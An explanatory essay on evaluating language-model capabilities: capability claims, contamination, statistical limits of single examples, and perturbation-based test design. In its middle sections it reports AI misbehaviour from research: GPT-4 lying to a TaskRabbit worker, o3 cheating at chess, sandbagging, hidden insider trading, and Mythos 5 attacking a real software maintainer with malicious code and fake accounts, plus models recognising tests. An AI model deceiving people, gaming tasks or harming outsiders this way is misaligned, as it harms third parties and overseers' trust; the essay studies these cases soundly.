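# Testing whether a language model has a general skill: systematic variation of test items and the limits of single examples

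## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large amount of writing until it can estimate the probability of each possible next word, or fragment of a word, in any passage. A user gives the model some text, called the prompt. The model picks a next fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. Picking fragments this way is called sampling, and it usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. Many recent models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering.

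People mostly test what a language model can do by asking it questions whose answers they already know. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a rule for scoring them. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, points out that a benchmark score is useful only as an estimate of how well the model does the tasks people care about, which are similar but not identical to the test questions. The estimate is unreliable if the model's training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and according to Fodor it often happens shortly after a benchmark becomes public.

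Contamination is hard to remove from training data because a search for exact copies misses much of it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes some of the items the developers removed from their training data. Several problems from a well-known mathematics benchmark appeared in Chinese, and some had been changed to require a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A popular puzzle about a short trip appeared with 50 metres in place of 500. The Chinese versions share almost no wording with the benchmark, but a model trained on them still learns the answer.

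A model that answers a test question correctly may have a general skill, or its training data may have included a very similar question. To tell which, we first need to be clear about what having the skill means.

### The four parts of a capability claim

The claim that a model can do arithmetic is too vague to test on its own. A tester has to decide whether it covers dividing thirty-digit numbers or solving word problems in Finnish, whether the model may use a calculator, whether it gets one attempt or a hundred, and how often it must be right.

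To be checkable, a claim that a model can do something must specify four things: a task, a range of inputs, the conditions, and a rate of success. "It can do arithmetic" specifies only the task, and only loosely. A complete claim might be that the model gives the right number at least 95% of the time on short English word problems that need one multiplication and one subtraction of whole numbers below 1,000, with no calculator, one attempt, and the default settings.

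A model's success rate under one set of test conditions may not hold under another, and there are many conditions to specify. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements that capability evaluations have in common. Its entry for operating context alone includes whether the tester reaches the model through a chat assistant or a bare programming interface, how much randomness the sampling settings allow, which tools the model has, and how much text it may produce. The wording of the prompt is a further condition.

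A benchmark's name tends to hide how varied its questions are. A broad knowledge test may include some questions that require recalling a name, some that require judging what is plausible, and some that require several steps of reasoning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives this as a reason to define a capability as a stable pattern of performance across stated conditions, regardless of which benchmark the questions come from. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that, in practice, researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

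Saying that a model "can" do something may refer to either its accuracy or its capability, which *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes. Accuracy is the probability *p* that a single attempt succeeds. Capability means that a right answer is among the responses the model might give at all, which in practice means that *p* exceeds a small threshold, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.05, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, but fifty attempts include at least one success about 92% of the time. That may be enough for a mathematician with software that rejects wrong proofs, but not for someone who asks a question once and acts on the answer.

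*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts a task as feasible only when the probability of success exceeds a set margin, to exclude lucky guesses. It treats a task as out of reach when the model fails every one of a large number of attempts, such as 128. Even after 128 failures, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%.

An average over many tasks also hides how consistently a model solves each one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with ten tasks and four attempts at each. Suppose one model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, while a second model solves nine tasks at least once but none of them on all four attempts. Both can have a pass rate of 60%, even though only the first solves any task reliably.

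A capability is therefore a matter of degree. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) argues that developers should expect occasional mistakes from a system that learns from examples, so they should measure its failure rate instead of declaring it faulty after one error.

The four-part claim is a working definition, and the field has no agreed one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists how to conceive of a model's capabilities among its open research questions. It names three candidates, which locate a capability in a domain of tasks, in the model's internal computations, or in hidden factors that account for its scores. The four-part definition commits us to no more than the tests can support, whereas words like "reasoning" imply more. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires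 Nomological Networks*, warns that people interpret such words as they would for another person. We expect someone who reasons well to handle both legal cases and number puzzles, and probably to have a good memory too. A model's score on number puzzles does not by itself justify these expectations.

### Four ways to arrive at 19

A model might be given this invented problem: "Pens come in boxes of 6. Mia buys 4 boxes and gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left?" Four boxes hold 24 pens, and 24 minus 5 is 19. Any current model should get this right. The problem is small enough that we can compare the rival explanations of a right answer.

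1. **Recall of the item.** The problem and its answer were in the training data, and the model reproduces the 19.
2. **Recall of a template.** The training data held many problems about boxes and giving things away, with small numbers like these. The model reproduces the usual solution, and does so reliably only with numbers that often occurred in it.
3. **A shortcut.** The model multiplies the first two numbers in the text and subtracts the third. The arithmetic is real, but the story plays no part in it, and a mention of Mia's age in the first sentence would be enough to spoil the result.
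4. **A general procedure.** The model's computation depends on which quantities the story describes and how they relate, and it gives right answers across the whole range that the capability claim covers.

Memorised patterns are answers or solution templates that a model reproduces from its training data, and they work only on items similar to those it has seen. A shortcut is a rule that lets a model answer the test items correctly without doing the intended task.

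*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. It defines memorisation as near-exact reproduction of a text seen before, which tolerates only slight changes to the wording. Comprehension, used more narrowly than in everyday speech, is the use of learned associations. The paper's example is a question about where Sammy should go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem.

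The second explanation can be true even when the training data contains no copy of the pen problem. A model that has seen three school problems of a certain type may have to work out the fourth, but a model that has seen ten thousand can answer the next one by completing a familiar pattern. Nwadike and colleagues therefore distinguish contamination by the test items themselves from contamination by the type of task. Searching for copies of test items will not reveal the second kind.

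Models can score well on a test by using shortcuts. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, describes how this happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test from 2012. In one of its sentences, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes what "it" refers to, and the designers thought that only knowledge of the world would let a model work out which object was meant. By 2020 language models scored above 90%, but simple word associations, such as "racecar" with "fast", were enough to solve more than a tenth of the items. Other researchers then deleted words such as "trophy" and "suitcase" from the sentences, or cut the first half of each sentence. The models still did better than chance, even though the remaining text should not have given them enough information to choose an answer.

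Stronger models still sometimes give correct answers that lack grounding in the evidence. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests AI agents on tracing faults to their root cause, found that this was true of 15% to 23% of correct answers, depending on the model. The share showed no clear relation to how capable the model was.

The four explanations can be ordered by how far success extends beyond the original item, but they are not sharply separated. A template that covers enough combinations of numbers is hard to distinguish from a rule. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on the claim. The rule "multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third" is enough if the claim is only that a model can solve problems with exactly the pen problem's sentence structure, but it is a shortcut if the claim is about word problems in general.

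These explanations are compatible, since a single model can reproduce the answers to famous puzzles, rely on templates for common school problems and compute the rest. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which the same network, trained on the same data, learned either brittle or general solutions depending on the training settings. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a model reasons or memorises, although there usually is one for a given range of inputs.

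### The step from a right answer to a skill

The tempting argument runs as follows. A model with the skill would answer 19. This model answered 19. So it has the skill.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, illustrates it with Socrates, who is always in a foul mood when he rises early. A foul mood doesn't prove that he rose early, because other things may annoy him. Similarly, a model without the skill may answer 19 by any of the first three routes.

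Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that a less obvious form of this error is common in their own field. Researchers assume that if an artificial network's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then the network does what people do. They find such a correlation and conclude that the network does what people do. This argument is formally valid, but there is no good reason to believe its first premise. The converse is more defensible, since a network that does what people do will correlate with human data, but the researchers' conclusion does not follow from it.

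Guest and Martin compare the situation to two mantelpiece clocks that look identical, though one is clockwork and the other digital. The faces show the time but not how the clocks work. Guest and Martin also note that researchers apply the premise selectively. When a network mistakes an altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, which no person would do, researchers rarely conclude that the network was never human-like and instead propose to improve it.

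Centaur is a language model that its makers trained further on more than ten million decisions by participants in psychological experiments. It predicts human choices well, and its makers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a model works as people do because its output matches theirs. They gave other language models a description of one of the experiments, without Centaur's extra training, and those models matched human choices about as well as Centaur had. This doesn't settle how Centaur works, but it means that the model's accuracy is a poor guide to its mechanism.

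Most people who use a model probably don't care whether it works like a human mind. Freiesleben makes the related point that talk of capabilities is justified because it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, whatever one thinks about their inner nature. But how a model works still affects what it can do. Two clocks with different mechanisms can both show the right time, but the mechanism determines when each will stop. Likewise, the way a model reaches a right answer determines which other problems it will fail. A model can have a capability without working like a human mind, but it must succeed across the range of problems the claim covers, and one right answer cannot establish that.

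The fallacy is one of deduction, but most learning from experience is inductive, so a right answer can still be evidence of a skill, to the extent that the answer would have been less likely without it. In the pen problem, all four explanations predict 19, so that answer gives very little reason to prefer one over another.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that infants and animals sometimes fail a test because of limited memory or motor control, and suggests that the demands of a test can also hide a language model's competence. It adds that high accuracy does not establish competence unless the testers have controlled for shallow heuristics.

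### Two kinds of understanding

People often ask whether a model "understands" a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for claims of understanding into three levels, using a classic psychological test as an example. In the test, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and the model has to predict where he will look for it.

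At the behavioural level, researchers score the model's answer. The model may answer "blue" because it keeps track of what Maxi believes, because it has seen the test before, or because it relies on some surface cue. At the representational level, researchers check whether they can read Maxi's belief off the model's internal activity, separately from the chocolate's real location. At the mechanistic level, they alter that activity and see whether the answer changes, since a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Van Duijn and colleagues regard robust behaviour, together with internal information shown to drive it, as strong support for a capability. They also report that for every capability they review, most of the evidence is behavioural.

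The second kind of understanding is the researcher's understanding of the model. A claim of this kind explains how the model gets its answer, for instance that a particular circuit, a part of the network's internal computation, produces the 19. Either kind of understanding can exist without the other. A model may solve word problems of every sort while nobody knows how. A researcher may also understand a model quite well and have found that it doesn't understand the problem, having shown that it multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third.

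Explanations that propose a circuit inside the model are open to the same logical error. If the proposed circuit predicts that the model will answer 19 to a given prompt, and it does, the explanation may still be wrong, because a wrong explanation could have predicted the same answer. An explanation therefore needs a stated range of inputs, just as a capability claim does. So far these ranges have tended to be small. Freiesleben notes that research on the inner workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition or the handling of a single place like Paris, and calls the results for broader capabilities fragmentary.

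## What does a single example show, and how has it misled researchers?

Suppose someone posts a screenshot of a model solving the pen problem. The weakest claim it could support is that the model solved the problem once. A stronger claim is that the model solves it at a useful rate, so that a person who asks tomorrow will probably get 19 too. The strongest is that the model succeeds across the task, with other objects, numbers and stories. A genuine screenshot proves that the model solved the problem once, but it is poor evidence of the rate and even poorer evidence of success across the task. Researchers go wrong when they show that something happened and then write as if they had shown how often, or how widely, it happens.

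### What a few attempts can establish

If a model's true success rate is *p* and its attempts are independent, it succeeds in all of *n* attempts with probability *p*^*n*. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is the smallest *p* that would give such a run at least a 5% chance. Setting *p*^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*). It is called a 95% bound because testers who always report it will overstate the true rate at most 5% of the time.

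| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A model that fails the same question nineteen times out of twenty can still get it right on a single try. To support a claim that a model is right at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 successes with no failures.

These figures assume that the tester reports every attempt, and people who share impressive examples usually don't. Suppose one model succeeds 5% of the time and another 95% of the time. If the tester makes one attempt and reports it whatever happens, the better model is 19 times as likely to produce a success, so a success is respectable evidence for the better model. If the tester makes twenty attempts and publishes a success whenever there is one, the better model almost always produces at least one, and the worse model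 does 64% of the time. A published success is then only about 1.6 times as likely with the better model. The published example looks the same in both cases, and readers rarely know how many attempts the tester made.

Even honest researchers can report selectively in this way. A researcher tries several phrasings, attributes the failures to bad prompts, and remembers the phrasing that worked. Other people then pass on the surprising results and ignore the dull ones.

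A perfect score is evidence only about the kind of item that the tester sampled. If a model answers the pen problem correctly twenty times in a row, its success rate on that exact question, with the same settings, is probably at least 86%. Recalling the answer, filling in a template, using a shortcut and applying a general procedure would all produce that record. Correct answers to twenty different problems, drawn at random from everything the capability claim covers, would support the same 86% figure for the whole range. The number of variants needed for each family of problems is a separate calculation.

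### A horse and two chimpanzees

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. Crowds watched him get many answers right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans did well only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. People were unconsciously giving him small cues to stop tapping. Hans usually gave the correct number, but the spectators misunderstood what task he was doing because every demonstration had included someone who knew the answer.

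Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, see a similar mistake in early claims about image-recognition networks. These networks labelled photographs about as accurately as people do, but their errors on altered photographs, such as mistaking a panda for a gibbon, showed that they relied largely on textures and other surface features.

The ape language projects of the 1960s and 1970s relied more on memorable single observations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells the history of these projects. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have combined the two signs to name something new, much as a speaker of a language would, or she may just have named the water and then the bird.

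Washoe's 132 signs can form more than 17,000 ordered pairs, so over several years of signing, some pairs will seem apt by chance. To judge the swan episode, we would need to know how many of her combinations matched nothing in sight. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the researchers recorded the most impressive feats but did not estimate how often they would occur by chance.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, initially hoped that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for his relatives in the African jungle. His team documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was little more than "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" repeated in varying order. Terrace proposed that Nim had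 simply learned that he got what he wanted sooner if he made a flurry of signs for it.

Terrace published these results in 1979, and the field soon lost its funding. Nim was only one animal, so his record could not settle what every ape might learn, but it did undermine the existing evidence. Selected moments like the swan would have looked just as good whether or not the animals had any grammar.

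### Two famous examples from GPT-4

In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of OpenAI's model GPT-4. Much of its evidence consisted of showcase examples. In the best-known example, the researchers asked the model to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for diagrams. They repeated the request three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved.

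The researchers also deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which it did. This is some evidence that the model connected lines of code with parts of the animal. But each of the three drawings came from a different version of the model, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Outsiders could not repeat the test because OpenAI never released those versions. The researchers acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal, but far more people heard the paper's title than this caveat. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, mentions the unicorn as an anecdotal test that people often use to argue for significant cognitive abilities. Later models are far more capable, but that doesn't change which conclusions the three drawings justified in 2023.

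The other example comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. During a test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The story spread widely, and Summerfield and colleagues note that it appeared in a New York Times article on how AI could destroy humanity.

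Most retellings leave out that a researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit, and that the researcher browsed the web for the model because it could not. Summerfield and colleagues take both facts from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the researcher hinted that the model should lie. Rushing reports that Mitchell also doubted whether GPT-4 had the kind of beliefs that lying requires.

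The test showed that GPT-4, with a good deal of help, once produced a false statement that served the goal it had been given. That was worth reporting in 2023. The test did not establish that an AI had even once decided by itself to hire and deceive a person, as the popular version of the story claims.

### The dispute over anecdotes in research on scheming

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They retell the story of the apes to criticise research on scheming, the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. They argue that researchers have relied on striking excerpts, often left out control conditions, failed to define what would count as scheming, and described the results in language that assumes the models have intentions. They do not say that scheming is impossible or even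 unlikely in future models.

A study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, illustrates the problem with controls. Researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it gave more wrong answers than a model told to answer correctly. They took this as a warning to governments about how far to trust tests of capability. Summerfield and colleagues point out that one would also expect this result if models simply follow instructions.

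They are less critical of a study in which models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and they accept that this was cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves because these might be meant to confuse the opponent, although an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

A menacing scenario can make an ordinary result look worse than it is. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert, then informed it that another was better, nobody would be alarmed to see the model waver between the two. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming experiments have the same structure but involve blackmail or resistance to being shut down instead of desserts.

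Some of the criticised researchers had limited their claims from the start. In one experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers wrote that they treated their single example as "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues approve of such caveats but observe that other people then cite the work as firmer evidence than it is. Titles also contribute to this. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* is a fair title if "capable" means that the behaviour occurs under some conditions, but many readers will take it to mean that the models tend to scheme.

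Summerfield and colleagues also answer several objections they expect. One is that anecdotes are good enough for someone worried about the worst case. They reply with the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. One such call could be cheating or an honest mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. Another objection is that the stakes are so high that any sign of scheming should count. They answer that people who adjust their reading of the evidence to the stakes are prone to groupthink.

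The reply is correct about belief, but it doesn't address a sensible version of the objection. A government can reasonably take precautions against a danger that it thinks has a 5% chance of being real, without pretending that the chance is 50%. Summerfield and colleagues do concede that models change every few months and that a study with every possible control may arrive too late to matter.

Behaviour is still some evidence of ability. According to Rushing, several critics of AI testing rely on the rule that success on a test is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the model could have it, such as a connection between its words and the things they stand for. He argues that this rule has an absurd consequence, which can be illustrated with invented numbers.

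Suppose a model needs a certain feature to have the ability, there is a 50% chance that it has the feature, and 40% of models with the feature have the ability. The model then has a 20% chance of having the ability. Now it passes a test. Success counts as evidence among models with the feature, so suppose it raises their chance of having the ability from 40% to 80%. But we don't know whether this model has the feature, so under the rule its overall chance must stay at 20%. This is possible only if the chance that it has the feature falls from 50% to 25%. Passing the test would therefore make the feature less likely, and failing would make it more likely. If we reject that conclusion, we have to accept that success is some evidence of the ability, though we can still disagree about how much.

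### When one example is enough

A single verified exception disproves a general claim. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was about polynomial maps, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If this determinant is a constant other than zero, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map could then undo it everywhere.

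In July 2026, work with the AI system Claude Fable led to a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows calculus can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). This one example is enough to disprove the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

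The counterexample is less conclusive about Fable. We don't know how many other open problems people have given the model without result, so we can't infer a success rate. The counterexample is still much better evidence of skill than a 19 on the pen problem. Fable could hardly have recalled a counterexample that mathematicians had sought and not found. Luck is also a poor explanation, because more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to vanish, and Tao thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

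Safety decisions sometimes require only evidence that a behaviour can occur. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken harmful actions against real people on the open internet. Its report described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", and that was reason enough to change the tests without knowing the exact rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access had been standard in these tests and no longer is.

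For other decisions the rate does matter, and it depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate set of cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three such cases in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where it thought the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. After learning of a fourth case, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which makes the rate one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into a real system.

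A single failure is as weak a guide as a single success. A model that succeeds 95% of the time still fails one attempt in twenty, and a flaw in the test may also cause a failure. Voudouris and colleagues describe early studies in which researchers concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. The experimenters hid a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs searched badly, but later work found that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that they have the ability. Language models have likewise failed at sums with long numbers, partly because they process text in fragments that can split a number in awkward places, and they did much better when researchers reduced that problem.

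### From one incident to measured rates

The July 2026 incident is a good example of how to follow up a striking event. AISI had given models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which they had to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The model referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

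AISI's *Incident Report* counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, in 43 runs. That is already a rate, though a rough one, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to one in three. But it came from a single challenge, and it doesn't show whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real.

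In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to find out. When a model's record of a long task grows too long for it to process, the software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to sixteen statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the internet. They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.

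With all sixteen statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 runs. By the formula above, the lower bound on the true rate is 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Yet when they asked the model directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

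Each replay began at a point where Mythos 5 had already settled on the attack. The model had reached that point in only a minority of the original runs, so the 25 out of 25 result does not show that it attacks someone in every cybersecurity test.

To see whether the behaviour occurred outside this one challenge, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1 did so in one run of 300, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. A reader who saw only one attack by each of the two Mythos models could not tell that Mythos 5 attacks about 180 times as often as Mythos 5.1.

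Järviniemi and colleagues explain the behaviour of Mythos 5 as "motivated reasoning", the sort of mentalistic term that Summerfield and other colleagues at AISI had warned against a year earlier. Olli Järviniemi had co-written one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, on apparent deception by a simulated company's AI assistant. This time the researchers supported the term with counts. They listed fifteen kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, although many human programmers keep such files. Every bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did. This is good evidence of a bias. The researchers suspect that the cause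 is training that rewards finished tasks, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

The low rates for some newer models are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it respects the limits it has been given. Later Claude models did so much more often. They may have attacked less because they are better behaved or because they recognised the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine which. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may instead overstate how often it would attack a target it took to be real, because it wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

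## How are variants designed to separate a skill from a memorised pattern?

All four explanations of the pen problem predict 19, so a tester has to find a question for which they predict different answers and make sure a wrong answer would be evidence that the model lacks the skill.

### From a claim to a set of variants

The original question is called the seed item, and a planned change to it is called a perturbation. Variants that all change the same thing, such as the wording or the numbers, form a perturbation family. A variant is an invariance test if the correct answer stays the same, and an answer-changing test if it doesn't.

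The design then goes as follows.

1. State the claim. The example given earlier covered short English word problems with one multiplication and one subtraction. A variant in which Mia finds pens needs an addition, so the tester must either widen the claim now or leave that variant out.
2. List the rival explanations of a right answer. For the pen problem these are recall of the item, recall of a template, and the shortcut "multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third".
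3. For each rival, choose a change on which it and the skill predict different answers, and write both predictions down.
4. Write the variants, several for each change.
5. Check that each variant has the answer it should have and is about as hard as the seed item.
6. Add an identity control, a repeat run with nothing changed.
7. Run everything with the same model version and settings, and compare the answers with the predictions.

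Starting at step 4, with whatever edits a computer can make easily, may produce thousands of variants on which every explanation predicts the same answer.

### The families and what each can rule out

Paraphrases change the wording and keep the meaning. They can rule out recall that depends on the exact wording, but a model may recognise a familiar problem from its names and numbers alone.

Format changes keep the wording but alter the layout or the way the model has to respond. *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) relabels the options of multiple-choice questions from A–D to U–X, reverses their order, and turns one question into a series of true-or-false judgements. These changes will expose a model that has memorised only that the answer is B. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool for small edits such as typos and doubled spaces. It gives examples in which only the question changes and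 every character of the options and answer key stays the same.

Changing names tests whether particular people or objects prompt the model to recall a memorised pattern. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaced every character's name with a random alternative in 341 school mathematics problems.

Changing the numbers in an item is a stronger test of recall, because the memorised answer becomes wrong. Uncommon numbers can also expose a template that works only with common ones. But a shortcut that computes with whatever numbers appear in the item will still pass. Reordering the sentences or adding an irrelevant fact is more likely to expose it.

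Some answer-changing edits keep the numbers but change the relation between the quantities, for example by replacing "gives away" with "finds". Counterfactual variants replace a familiar rule with an unfamiliar one, such as counting in base eight, where "10" means eight. Unanswerable versions remove something the solution needs, or add something impossible, so the right response is to point out the problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses five kinds of unanswerable question: missing information, fabricated evidence, values nobody can know yet, invented entities and impossible premises.

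The table gives the predictions for the pen problem, with "recall" short for recall of the item.

| Change to the pen problem | Skill | Recall | Template | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Paraphrase: "Mia buys 4 boxes of pens, each holding 6, and gives 5 pens away" | 19 | 19, if it recognises the problem | 19 | 19 |
| Format: each sentence on its own line, in capitals | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
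| Names: Tomas buys candles | 19 | 19, if it recognises the problem | 19 | 19 |
| Common numbers: boxes of 8, buys 3, gives away 7 | 17 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Uncommon numbers: boxes of 37, buys 23, gives away 68 | 783 | 19 | Often wrong | 783 |
| Order: "Mia gives away 5 pens from the 4 boxes she has bought. Pens come in boxes of 6" | 19 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| Irrelevant fact: "Mia is 9 years old" comes first | 19 | 19 | 19 | 50 |
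| Answer-changing edit: "gives away" becomes "finds" | 29 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Counterfactual rule: read all numbers, and write the answer, in base eight | 23 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Unanswerable: "Pens come in boxes", with no number | Points out the gap | 19 | Some number | No prediction |

The paraphrase, format and name variants do little to separate the explanations. Changing one phrase, from "gives away" to "finds", separates the skill from all three rival explanations.

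Even an answer of 29 would not prove that the model has the general skill. It may have a second template for finding things, or a shortcut that adds whenever the word "finds" appears. A tester can guard against these possibilities by combining changes. Suppose Mia is 9 years old, pens come in boxes of 37, and she buys 23 boxes and finds 68 pens. The answer is 919, which a model is unlikely to reach by luck or by recalling a familiar problem. If the model fails, however, the tester can't tell which change was responsible, so combined variants are best used alongside single changes.

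A correct answer to the counterfactual variant in base eight is good evidence that the model follows the stated rules, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it can't solve ordinary word problems. The model may have failed because the variant also requires a skill that isn't part of the claim being tested.

### Older versions of the idea

Software testers faced a similar problem long before language models. They usually give no further attention to a test once a program passes it. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed that testers instead assume the program is faulty despite its right answer, think of a fault the test could have missed, and build a new test to expose it.

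One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the target 25, it correctly returns position 6. But a bug makes the program skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. Searching for 18 or 40, the neighbours of 25, reveals the bug.

The method also works when nobody knows the right answer. For example, it is hard to check that a route through a large road network is the shortest, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance between two towns must be the same in both directions. A program that gives two different distances has an error, even if nobody knows which distance is wrong. Testers call this kind of required connection a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review 93 studies that combine the method with language models in *Bidirectional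 Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. They describe four phases: choose the source inputs, transform them, run the system on all of them, and check whether the outputs satisfy the relation. They stress that a relation is a necessary condition, so breaking it indicates a fault, but satisfying it does not prove the outputs right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted metamorphic testing to language software in a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are batches of simple questions with known answers. Invariance tests make changes that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint to an airline. Directional tests make changes that should move the output in a certain direction,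 or at least not in the opposite direction. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a message should not make a program rate the message as more positive.

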